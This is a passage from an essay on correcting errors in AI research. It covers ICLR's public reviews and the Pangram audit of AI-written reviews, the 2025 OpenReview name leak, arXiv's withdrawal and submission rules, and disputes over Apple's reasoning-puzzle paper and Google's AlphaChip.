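Both comments complained that a paper left out the critic's own prior work, and neither claimed that a reported number was wrong. This makes sense because people whose work is left out have a personal reason to write a comment and already know the literature. Someone who suspects a bug in a stranger's code has less to gain and much more work to do. Schaeffer and colleagues say that submissions which only challenge attribution should not qualify for their proposed refutations track, so complaints like Kirsch's would still need another venue.

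Two comments chosen by a group that wants a different system can't show how often comments find real errors or change decisions. A researcher measuring that would have to compare papers that received critical comments with similar papers that didn't, because controversial papers attract comments and may also have worse reviews. ICLR's openness would help, since anyone can download the pages in bulk.

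### Auditing the reviewers

In November 2025 somebody downloaded the reviews in bulk to study the reviewers. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had submitted a paper to ICLR 2026 and suspected that language models had written some of its reviews. Miryam Naddaf reported this in *Nature*, and Glasswings' *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025) reposted part of her article. Neubig told her that the reviews were wordy, full of bullet points, and asked for analyses that reviewers in the field don't usually request. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan every submission and review. Max Spero, chief executive of Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, answered the next day.

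*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes how Pangram collected the papers and reviews through OpenReview's API and ran the reviews through EditLens, a new classifier. EditLens sorts text into five grades: fully human-written, light, medium or heavy AI editing, and fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated, and more than half showed some AI involvement.

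Pangram measured EditLens's false positive rate by running it on reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT. EditLens marked about one in 1,000 as lightly edited, one in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. Even if it labeled one human-written review in 1,000 as fully AI-generated, that would account for only about 76 of the 15,899, so false positives on human writing can't explain the 21%.

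The line between heavy editing and full generation is less certain. ICLR let reviewers use language models for spelling and grammar, but a review that a model writes outright may breach its code of ethics. Some reviewers probably wrote rough notes and had a model turn them into paragraphs. The 2022 reviews include no such cases, so they can't show how often EditLens misgrades them. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a commentary on the audit, notes that EditLens also seems to have missed some reviews that a model had clearly written. Outsiders couldn't easily run EditLens at the time, because only customers in a private test had access. But Pangram published its results, so authors could compare them with the reviews they had received.

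Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were leaving the judgement to the model as well as the writing. That may be true of many reviewers, but those who let a model write a review may be less careful or more generous to begin with, and the audit can't separate the two explanations. In ICML's randomised experiment, average scores were nearly identical whether or not the rules allowed language models, though the experiment tested the effect of the rules, not of fully AI-written reviews.

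The audit also doesn't measure whether the reviews were right, but it does suggest how much independent human checking papers received. If each paper had four reviews and AI-written reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have at least one AI-written review and about 20% would have two or more. If models tend to make the same mistakes, the papers with two or more had fewer independent readers than reviews.

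ICLR said that it had expected these problems and had already written rules for them. It thanked the community for its large-scale analyses, which it said were possible because ICLR makes reviews public. The organisers then ran two detectors, told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and asked them to treat this as one sign of quality among others. In its retrospective, ICLR calls the accuracy of such detectors "far from perfect" and explains that it did not want to punish reviewers whose judgements were reasonable and who had only used AI to help with the writing. The retrospective gives no count of flagged reviews, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 21%. Semafor later wrote that the conference itself had found the 21%, but the figure is Pangram's estimate.

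### The November 2025 leak

On 27 November 2025, days after Pangram published its results, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that let people look up the names of anonymous authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then somebody had collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, and the dataset was circulating online, according to the timeline in ICLR (2025).

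Early the next morning, the organisers found that one user was posting public comments on 600 papers, naming their reviewers. OpenReview blocked the user, and the organisers deleted the comments and froze all public commenting. They also heard that some authors and reviewers had tried to collude. Outsiders had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes.

The bug dated from the start of the discussion period, and ICLR had reports that people might have been exploiting it since 11 November. The organisers therefore couldn't tell which changes of score in those weeks were honest. They considered restarting the process with new reviewers, but decided that this would create too much work and disrupt other conferences. They took these steps instead:

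- They stopped the discussion between authors and reviewers.
- They put every review and score back to its state at the start of the discussion.
- They gave each paper a new area chair, whom the leaked data did not name.
- They asked the new area chairs to read the original reviews and the discussion so far and to judge how it would have ended.

This protected the decisions from bribery, but it also undid legitimate corrections. If a reviewer had lowered a score after finding a flaw in the second week, or raised one after accepting the authors' answer, that change disappeared from the review. The new area chair could still find the reasoning in the discussion, but had to look for it while handling extra work. ICLR gave area chairs more time, let them ask for a smaller load, and grouped them in threes to consult each other on hard cases.

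ICLR reports in its retrospective that reviewers' opinions and acceptances were related in much the same way as in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. The similarity is reassuring about the overall standard, but it is weaker evidence about individual papers, since two committees can accept the same share of submissions and still choose quite different ones, as the NeurIPS experiments showed.

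Other venues had used OpenReview too. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) says the effect there was very minor because reviewers had finished nearly all their reviews. In *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, NeurIPS warned people not to share the leaked names or retaliate against reviewers. As ICML began recruiting for 2026, its organisers promised in *To Our Reviewers* (2025) not to tolerate harassment or misuse of the information.

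### Public text and private names

The leak is strong evidence that reviewers are right to fear reprisals. Within about a day, someone had started naming them in public, and reviewers were already receiving threats. According to ICLR, many of the people responsible came from outside its community, so a conference's usual penalties would have had little effect on them. Inside the community the risk lasts longer, because a reviewer who recommends rejection this year may be judged by the same authors next year.

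That is a good argument for hiding reviewers' names, but a weaker one for hiding their reviews. Pangram needed only the text of the reviews, and so does a reader who wants to know which objections a committee overrode. The conference can punish reviewers without naming them publicly, because it already knows who they are. Under ICLR's rules, reviewers who write poor reviews and ignore the area chairs' warnings can have their own papers rejected.

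Public reviews do make a leak of reviewers' names more harmful. At ICLR, a leaked name connects the reviewer to a permanent public criticism that the authors' future employers can find with a search, whereas in a closed system only a few people have seen the report. Some reviewers may write more blandly because of this, which makes their reviews less useful for finding errors.

Anonymity also makes fraud easier. Investigations in 2024 and 2025 uncovered 94 reviewer and meta-reviewer profiles on OpenReview that used fake identities. Readers can't detect a fake identity when the reviewer's name is hidden, so the conference has to check.

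Outside critics often have less protection than reviewers. Schaeffer and Kirsch both commented under their own names, and Schaeffer soon faced public accusations in return. A first-year student who finds a mistake in a famous lab's paper may reasonably decide to keep quiet. A conference could protect such critics as it does reviewers, by verifying their identities and keeping their names private. It would still need moderators who can act quickly, because the user who named reviewers on 600 papers did so in public comments.

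## Posting on arXiv before review

arXiv does not have the moderation problem that ICLR faced in November 2025, because it has no comment section. A reader who finds a mistake in a preprint can write to the authors, complain on another website or post a paper about it. The authors can correct the preprint whenever they like, without asking an editor or a program chair.

### What arXiv checks and what it keeps

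arXiv relies on hundreds of volunteer moderators. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, they check that a submission is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers. If it looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. Nobody checks the proofs or reruns the experiments. Moderators can force authors to correct or retract a paper, but *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) put such cases at under 0.1% of submissions and noted that it is usually readers who spot a problem.

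Many preprints never get any other check. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) traced a sample of computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017. Peer-reviewed venues had published 65.7% of them under the same title and 11.4% under a changed title or with other modifications. The remaining 22.9% had no published version.

Authors can't edit a public preprint without leaving a trace. Each replacement gets a new version number, and according to *Submission Version Availability*, arXiv shows the newest version by default and keeps the older ones as a permanent part of the scientific record. Authors can explain what changed in the Comments field, a line of free text on the paper's page. *To replace an article* asks them to give a reason and warns that readers "will generally assume the worst" if they don't. But the reason can be as short as "typos corrected", and a new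 version number alone doesn't show whether an error was fixed, because authors also post new versions for translations, longer editions and new attempts at a famous proof.

According to *Withdrawing an article*, withdrawing a paper similarly creates a new version, with a public reason in place of the paper. Earlier versions stay readable under a banner that tells readers about the withdrawal.

An author who finds an error in an ICML paper can correct the arXiv copy within days, but changing the proceedings copy requires the volume editor's permission. The two copies may then differ, and someone who reads only the proceedings copy won't see the correction.

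### How often authors withdraw

Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) worked with arXiv to collect every withdrawal up to September 2024, more than 14,000 papers in all. They used a language model to sort the stated reasons into ten categories and checked 1,620 of its decisions by hand. The most common reason, in 6,018 cases (about 40%), was a critical error such as a broken proof or a flawed experiment. Another 3,143 papers were withdrawn as incomplete, 2,843 because they had become part of another publication, and only 136 for plagiarism.

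Authors withdrew 1.3% of papers in the machine learning category and 1.5% in computer vision, but 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry. These figures are best treated as rough, because they are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of about 0.5% (14,000 withdrawals among roughly 2.6 million submissions).

If the gap between the fields is real, it probably doesn't mean that mathematicians make more mistakes. An error in the main proof can leave a mathematics paper with nothing to report, whereas a machine learning paper with a badly tuned baseline still has a method, some code and several other tables, so its authors can revise it or leave it as it is. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 36% of TMLR papers, so even if many of those flags were wrong, only a small share of the errors in AI papers lead to withdrawal.

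The reasons that authors give are often too vague to be useful. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that 2,190 of the same 6,018 cases had comments that clearly named an error. Some precise comments were suspect too, because several authors had blamed "a crucial sign error in equation 1" in identical words, which seem to come from a template that arXiv once supplied.

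### Rules for critics

arXiv accepts short criticisms that would not stand alone as papers. Under *Policies for specific content types*, the author of such a "comments-on" paper must put the original's arXiv number in the title or the Comments field, and the original authors may post a reply. Each critic gets one comment per paper. Any further points, and any later rounds of the argument, have to go up as new versions of the first comment or reply.

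By default, arXiv does not attach a comment to the paper it criticizes. A reader of the comment can easily find the original, but a reader of the original has to search through the papers that cite it to find the comment, unless the original's authors mention it.

Several recent rules, all responses to a flood of AI-written submissions, affect critics as a side effect.

The first, from October 2025, applies only to computer science. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv will consider them. arXiv complained that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies", 404 Media reported. According to The Decoder, ordinary research papers are unaffected, so a refutation with a counterexample or a rerun experiment should still be allowed. A critique that argues, without new results,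 that a field is misreading its evidence looks much more like a position paper. If moderators treat it as one, it can't go on arXiv until a journal or conference has accepted it. The position paper by Schaeffer and colleagues came out a few months before the rule and would now need to be accepted by a journal or conference first.

The second rule, in force since 21 January 2026, requires first-time posters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Previously, an institutional email address was enough. A chemist who spots a false claim about chemistry in an AI paper may now have to find an AI researcher to endorse them, and some of the obvious candidates will be colleagues of the people they are criticising.

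In May 2026 arXiv also announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit AI output without checking it. CERN Courier (2026) gives invented references and leftover chatbot remarks as examples of the evidence required. Moderators flag a case, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can appeal. After the suspension, arXiv will take the authors' papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them, according to ETV Bharat (2026). The rule also applies to critics who draft rebuttals with a language model, though an honest mistake in the argument would not be enough for a suspension.

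Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a stopgap and reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier. Papers that moderators decline still count towards the limit, and a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, according to The Insider (2026).

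Few critics write more than two papers a month, so the limit mostly rules out criticism on a very large scale. One person posting a separate comment on each of the 2,200 ICML papers in the project that Abid reports on would need about 92 years. Whether replacements of existing papers count toward the limit matters more in practice, but telescoper (2026), who writes the astronomy blog In the Dark, could not find an answer in arXiv's FAQ. If they do count, correcting an old paper would use half of a researcher's allowance for new papers that month.

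### More readers, earlier

If an ICML 2026 submission was posted on arXiv on the day of the deadline, readers had 92 days to find mistakes before ICML made its decision, and the authors could fix them before the final version.

The gain can be large even if each reader is careless. If every reader independently has a probability q of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of n readers notices it is

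1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each reader has a 1% chance of noticing an error, four reviewers have about a 4% chance of finding it between them, while 300 readers have about a 95% chance. In practice the gain is smaller, because most people skim and they tend to miss the same things. A reader who notices the error also has to tell somebody, and arXiv has no quick way to do that in public.

Early posting also gives a wrong result the same 92 days to spread. arXiv includes replacements and withdrawal notices in its regular announcements, according to *Availability of submissions*, but its daily emails leave out replacements after the fifth version. Someone who read the first version in March has to notice the title again in June to learn of a correction this way. A link without a version number opens the newest version, so people who go back to the page will see the correction, but people who saved the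 PDF or know the result only from another paper won't.

### Apple's puzzles and a joke reply

In June 2025, Apple researchers posted *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. The researchers tested the models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In the river crossing puzzle, pairs of characters cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero, which the researchers took as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

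Three days after the paper reached arXiv, Alex Lawsen posted a reply with three objections, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author.

The first objection was correct. The river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the Apple group had marked the models as failing those versions. But the models were already failing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles did not cause the collapse in accuracy.

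The second objection was that the models ran out of output tokens. A solution with N discs takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The reply assumed about five tokens per move, but its formula squared the number of moves, as if the model had to rewrite the whole list at every step. For ten discs, that gives about 5.2 million tokens, while writing the list once takes about 5,100. Two of the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, which is enough for 13 discs at five tokens per move, although their reasoning also uses some of it. Their accuracy collapsed at around eight to ten discs, so the token limit can explain the failures on the largest puzzles but probably not the collapse itself.

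Finally, the reply reported that models did well when asked for a short program that solves the puzzle. This tests whether a model knows the procedure, but the Apple group had found that models still failed at about the same point when the prompt contained the algorithm, so the models' difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure.

Lawsen later wrote on his blog that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it contained mistakes. By then many people had shared it as a serious rebuttal. In July a Spanish group reran the puzzles and reported the results in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The models solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even with the output limit taken into account. On this evidence, the Apple group was wrong about the river crossings and at least partly right about the Tower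 of Hanoi.

The first valid correction took three days, far less than a conference would have needed to publish one. But it also contained a false formula, and nobody posted a careful test of both papers on arXiv for about three more weeks.

### A paper that MIT disowned

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* began circulating in November 2024, and its author, an MIT doctoral student in economics, posted it on arXiv in December. It reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory, in random order, and that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Two well-known MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in the press.

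In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience of materials research asked them how the tool worked, and why he had never heard of a laboratory with such gains. They could not answer his questions and took the matter to MIT, which began a confidential review. On 16 May, about five months after the paper reached arXiv, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research.

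Making the paper available to thousands of people did not help much. The data were private and the laboratory was unnamed, so the q in the formula above was close to zero for nearly every reader. It took someone who knew how materials laboratories work to ask the right question.

MIT told the author to withdraw the paper, but the author did not. MIT then asked arXiv to do it, though it said it understood that only authors could request a withdrawal. arXiv marked the paper as withdrawn. Its administrators sometimes withdraw papers without the authors, and Rao and colleagues counted 134 such withdrawals for breaches of policy. MIT also asked the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which was considering the paper, to drop it.

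This is one of the few preprint disputes in which someone with access to private evidence gave a verdict. MIT was not entirely independent, since the author was its student, but wanting to protect its reputation could have led it to stay silent as easily as to disown the work. Because of student privacy rules, it did not explain what the review had found. Readers know they shouldn't rely on the paper, but MIT has not told them whether the experiment took place.

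### Critics who corrected themselves

The dispute over "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" took place almost entirely on arXiv. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan posted the defence in August 2024. The defence protects an image classifier by combining predictions from several of the model's layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Attackers usually find misleading inputs by following the model's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the model towards a wrong answer. The defence held up well against several strong attacks of this type.

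Zhang and colleagues posted a refutation in November. They argued that the defence suffered from gradient masking, meaning that its randomness and its way of combining predictions made the gradient useless to an attacker without making the classifier much harder to fool. They adapted standard attacks to get around this. Each attack could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and the score was the share of images the model still classified correctly.

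| Image dataset | Original claim | Refutation, first version | Refutation, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 1% | 14% |

The revised figures come from the version in which Zhang and colleagues fixed their own errors. Their conclusion still held, because 14% accuracy is far below the 48% claimed for the defence. But the 1% in the first version had made the defence look almost worthless, and anyone who quoted that figure was now overstating how badly it failed.

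arXiv handled this about as well as its design allows. The corrected numbers appear by default, the old ones are still there to compare, and nobody had to persuade an editor. But the correction depended on Zhang and colleagues rechecking their own work after they had apparently won the argument. No one else was responsible for doing it.

### alphaXiv and PubPeer

arXiv has no comment section, but other websites let readers comment on its papers. alphaXiv, started by Stanford students, shows arXiv papers with a discussion alongside, where readers can attach questions or objections to particular passages. PubPeer, launched in 2012, has a page of comments for each paper and lets people post anonymously. It covers journal articles as well as preprints, and its browser extension alerts users when a paper they are viewing has comments.

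PubPeer has been used mostly in biology and medicine, where volunteers look for duplicated or altered images. Readers can see in the PDF that an image was copied from one experiment to another, and journals have editors who can act on a complaint. AI papers rarely contain such visible evidence, and most conferences have nobody to receive complaints. Many conference papers also lack a DOI, the permanent identifier that PubPeer uses to look up journal articles, so a critic may have to comment on the arXiv copy instead.

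There seems to be no published count of how many AI papers have critical comments on either site. AI researchers more often argue on X, blogs or OpenReview. alphaXiv has many AI readers, but it also offers summaries written by language models, so heavy traffic doesn't mean people are checking results.

The comments are also easy to overlook. The arXiv page for the withdrawal study by Rao and colleagues lists alphaXiv as one of seven tools for code, data and media, below the abstract, submission history and citation links. Readers have to switch the tool on to see anything from it, and those who go straight to the PDF never see the list. PubPeer comments are visible on arXiv only to readers who have the PubPeer extension.

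People have less reason to comment when few others will see what they write. A critic who spends a week on a careful objection may reach only a few readers, and the authors lose little by ignoring it. If more authors replied on alphaXiv, or mentioned serious objections in the arXiv Comments field, those objections would reach people who open the paper's arXiv page.

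## Comment-and-reply papers in journals

When a journal publishes a comment and the authors' reply, readers can find both from the original paper's page. arXiv, alphaXiv and PubPeer can't guarantee this. AI researchers rarely use journal comments, and the biggest dispute over a journal's AI paper took place mostly elsewhere.

### How a comment gets into a journal

*Nature* calls such a comment a Matters Arising. It normally goes through these steps:

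1. The critic writes to the authors of the original paper, who may be able to clear up the problem privately.
2. If they can't agree, the critic submits a short comment along with the correspondence.
3. The editors invite the authors to write a reply.
4. Reviewers read the comment and the reply.
5. If the editors accept the comment, the journal publishes it, usually with the reply, and links to it from the original paper.

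Journals in the Nature Portfolio family take these comments through the same online system as research articles, according to *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?*

Journals also limit what a comment can be about. The rules for *Matters Arising* in BMC Agriculture, a journal from the same publisher, exclude arguments based on scientific developments after the original paper came out. If a submission only points out an important error, the journal will usually publish a correction or retraction instead of a comment.

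If someone showed that a paper's KL divergence formula gives 0.19 when the right answer is 0, the journal would probably publish a correction. The argument that model-collapse experiments threw away all the human-written data would suit a comment, because it is about how to interpret undisputed results. Under a rule against criticizing papers on the basis of later work, a critic couldn't fault a 2021 method for losing to one invented in 2024.

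### Google's chip-placement paper

A computer chip contains large blocks called macros, which are mostly memory, and up to millions of small logic cells. Engineers decide early in the design where to place the macros, and the choice affects the chip's speed and power consumption. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) presented a program that learns to place macros by reinforcement learning. It tries layouts, gets a score for each and adjusts itself to score higher. They reported in *Nature* that in under six hours the program produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named it AlphaChip.

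The program places the macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler routine then positions the logic cells in clusters. Wiring up the whole chip takes too long to do for every attempt, so the program estimates the quality of a layout with a proxy cost. In the version that outside researchers later tested, this was

cost = wirelength + ½ density + ½ congestion

Density is how tightly the components are packed, and congestion is how crowded the wiring routes are. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared their program with human designers, with an academic program called RePlAce, and with simulated annealing. Annealing, a method from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck too early.

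The argument over these comparisons has lasted more than four years.

| Date | Event | Months after the paper |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | *Nature* publishes the paper | 0 |
| January 2022 | Google releases code | 7 |
| February 2023 | A team at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) posts an outside test | 20 |
| September 2023 | *Nature* adds an editor's note | 27 |
| April 2024 | *Nature* finishes its investigation, according to the authors | 34 |
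| September 2024 | *Nature* publishes an addendum and removes the note | 39 |
| November 2024 | Three of the authors post a defence on arXiv | 41 |
| December 2025 | A journal accepts the UCSD team's second test | 54 |

The earliest challenge came from several Google researchers, whose paper *Stronger Baselines* claimed that a properly implemented annealing program did better than the new method. Google refused to let them publish it. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) quotes a court declaration according to which an internal committee found the draft's claims "not scientifically backed by the experiments". Google also fired one of the researchers, who sued and alleged fraud. Google denied the allegation, and the two sides settled in May 2024, so no court ruled on it.

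The UCSD team posted *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) after rebuilding parts of the method that Google had released only as compiled programs. The team found that human experts usually beat Google's method. Andrew Kahng, one of the team's leaders, had reviewed Google's original paper for *Nature* and written the journal's accompanying commentary, Communications of the ACM reported. In June 2023 Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, combined the UCSD results with those in *Stronger Baselines* and argued that the *Nature* paper's claims did not hold up.

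On 20 September 2023, *Nature* warned in a note on the paper that "the performance claims in this article have been called into question". The next day it retracted Kahng's commentary because he had changed his mind about the research, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023). The journal also started a second round of peer review. Goldie and colleagues say it ended in their favour, and they quote a private message from a *Nature* editor who preferred an addendum to a correction because there was "little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* did not explain why it removed the note, so readers have to rely on Goldie and colleagues' quotation for its reasons.

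### Pre-training, computing power and baselines

Goldie and colleagues argue that the UCSD team tested a weaker method than the one in *Nature*. AlphaChip is meant to be trained on earlier chips before it is used on a new one. For the main results, Google pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 blocks (sections) of its AI chips, called TPUs. The UCSD team did not pre-train it, which Goldie and colleagues compare to testing the Go program AlphaGo before training it on any games. In one of Google's experiments, a version without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results the pre-trained version reached in six.

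The UCSD team left out pre-training because Google's release did not include scripts for it and Google has never released the 20 blocks. Google's instructions also said that training from scratch on Ariane, a public processor design, gave results as good as or better than the published ones. Goldie and colleagues reply that the code always supported pre-training, since this only means running it on several examples. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) instead objects that the "under six hours" in the abstract left out the time for pre-training, which the rival programs don't need.

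In August 2024 Google released a pre-trained model, and the UCSD team tested it. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues' *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* is the newest arXiv version of the 2023 preprint. When the team pre-trained AlphaChip on variations of Ariane, it took about as long to reach a good layout as when it was trained from scratch. But pre-training helped on a design with 532 macros, where training from scratch failed completely.

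The dispute over computing power is partly about how to interpret a 2022 paper from Google. The original experiments used 16 graphics processors (GPUs) and 512 programs collecting practice layouts, while the UCSD team used 8 GPUs and 26 programs. Goldie and colleagues cite the 2022 paper to show that more GPUs produce better layouts. Cheng and colleagues cite it to show that eight are enough, because Google's researchers attributed the gain mainly to the larger batches of data that eight GPUs could handle, and the UCSD team had used batches of that size. The 2022 experiment used at most eight GPUs, so it doesn't show what 16 would do.

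In their second test, Cheng and colleagues raised the number of collecting programs to 256 and doubled the length of training, which also answered a complaint that they had stopped training too early. Some runs still failed, and of two runs with identical settings on the same machine, one could succeed and the other fail.

Goldie and colleagues also objected to the test designs because they used older manufacturing technologies of 45 and 12 nanometres, while Google's own chips use 7 nanometres or less. They say they asked the UCSD team more than ten times for the files needed to repeat its 45-nanometre results and never got them. The second test added designs for an open 7-nanometre technology. The total wiring in the finished layouts, in metres, was as follows:

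| Design | AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | Simulated annealing | Commercial tool | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool Group | 27.2 | 26.9 | 23.3 | 24.6 |

AlphaChip used less wire than the human experts only on Ariane, the smallest of the three designs. It did better on timing, with smaller total violations than annealing in six of nine cases across all the technologies. But it needed far more computation. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, counting one GPU as ten ordinary processors, while annealing used 896 and the commercial tool fewer than 3.

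Researchers also disagree about which methods Google should have compared its own with. Markov writes that the *Nature* paper did not describe the human designers' qualifications or level of effort. He also argues that Google used RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its developers built it to place individual cells. Goldie and colleagues respond that before publication they wrote to Kahng, who helped develop RePlAce, to make sure they had the right settings.

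AlphaChip's developers consider the comparison with commercial tools unfair because those tools are secret and the version in the first UCSD test came out years after their method. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran three versions of the commercial tool on Ariane, going back to version 19.1, which predates the *Nature* paper. That version's wiring was about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its timing was worse. Google had run a blind study in May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 with three ties, and another by 15 to 1 with four ties. Google's licences don't allow it to publish a comparison that names the tools, so nobody outside Google can check these results.

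Part of the disagreement comes from the proxy cost. In the nine cases of the second UCSD test, the pre-trained AlphaChip has a lower proxy cost than RePlAce every time, but RePlAce needs less wire in six of them. Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts of Ariane and measured how well the proxy cost predicted the quality of the finished chip. They used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

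For wirelength, τ was 0.40, which means the proxy picked the better of two layouts about 70% of the time if there were no ties. For total timing violations, τ was 0.09, or about 55%, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had already said, about the first test, that weak correlations are normal for machine learning objectives. They also objected that it left out layouts with a high proxy cost. The second test also leaves out the worst layouts, which usually lowers a correlation. But designers have to choose among good layouts, so these are the comparisons that matter in practice.

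Several participants have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own paper. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and Kahng supervised his doctorate in the 1990s. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov did not disclose his job at Synopsys or his co-authorship of *Stronger Baselines*, which he presented as a separate evaluation. The April 2024 version of his preprint does mention Synopsys and his connection to Kahng, so the complaint about his job can apply only to the version that *Communications of the ACM* published in November 2024. ACM has since announced, in a notice on that version, that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures.

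The evidence from public designs now favours the critics. Annealing and commercial software usually do as well as AlphaChip or better, with a small fraction of the compute. These results don't settle how AlphaChip compares on Google's own chips, because the released model was trained on TPU blocks and may do worse on other kinds of design. Nobody outside Google can repeat the main experiment without the original blocks. Google has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of TPU, including 25 in Trillium. This shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that other methods would have done worse.

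An ordinary comment and reply might have brought out the main objections sooner. Goldie and colleagues say they learned of the first UCSD test only when it came out and would gladly have helped fix it. The UCSD team had been questioning other Google engineers since April 2022, and according to Goldie and colleagues, those engineers had warned it about the shortage of computing power. If the team had been required to write to Goldie and colleagues first, as *Nature*'s procedure requires, it would probably have heard about pre-training before publication, and reviewers could have weighed both sides' arguments together. Nearly three years passed between the first test and the acceptance of the second.

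### Two smaller exchanges

Machine learning researchers have also used journal comments for less dramatic disagreements. In 2005 Tsang, Kwok and Cheung published Core Vector Machines in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). It was a fast method for training support vector machines, classifiers that separate two groups of data with the widest possible gap. Gaëlle Loosli and Stéphane Canu found some of the reported results surprising, so they reran part of the experiments and got results that partly contradicted the original ones. They traced the difference to the stopping criterion, the rule a program uses to decide that its answer is good enough. JMLR published their comment in 2007.

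A stopping rule can make a large difference to a comparison of speed. If two programs both halve their remaining error every second, but one stops when the error reaches 1% of its starting value and the other at 0.01%, the first takes about seven seconds and the second about thirteen. The first looks nearly twice as fast, although the programs are equally fast. A reviewer can't detect this from a table of running times alone, but someone who reruns the programs can.

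Distill, an online machine learning journal, tried a faster format in 2019. That May, Ilyas and colleagues posted *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* on arXiv. Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that they work because classifiers rely on patterns that people can't see but that help predict what is in ordinary images. To test this, they altered images so that a classifier misidentified them, labelled each image with that wrong answer, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the changes must have carried useful information.

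In August 2019, about three months after the preprint of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* appeared, Distill published six invited comments on the paper together with the original authors' responses. In one comment, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not contain useful patterns. The authors accepted that such examples exist, but replied that their thesis required only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns. The exchange narrowed the claim without refuting it, and readers can follow the whole argument in one place.

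Schaeffer and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nakkiran's comment had only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized. They use this to argue that critics need a more prominent venue. Citation counts are a weak measure of how many people knew about the criticism, because some authors may have cited the discussion as a whole, and many cite the original paper for its methods or as background. But a researcher deciding whether to take a month to write a comment would notice the difference in credit.

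### Why AI has so few of these papers

Comment-and-reply papers are rare in AI mainly because few leading results appear in journals. A comment needs a journal that published the original paper and still has editors to handle the dispute, which papers at ICML or NeurIPS lack. AlphaChip was an exception because Google's researchers published it in *Nature*. Distill got round the problem by discussing a preprint it had not published, but it stopped publishing new work in 2021. Schaeffer and colleagues want to bring something like the journal format to conferences, with the original authors taking part in the review.

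Journals are also slow by the standards of the field. *Nature* published its addendum just over a year after its editor's note. The second UCSD test was in review for 263 days, from 18 March to 6 December 2025, and went through two revisions. Google meanwhile kept updating its code. The second test used a version about two and a half years newer than the first, and the UCSD team had to explain in its paper what had changed.

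## Critique papers at machine learning conferences

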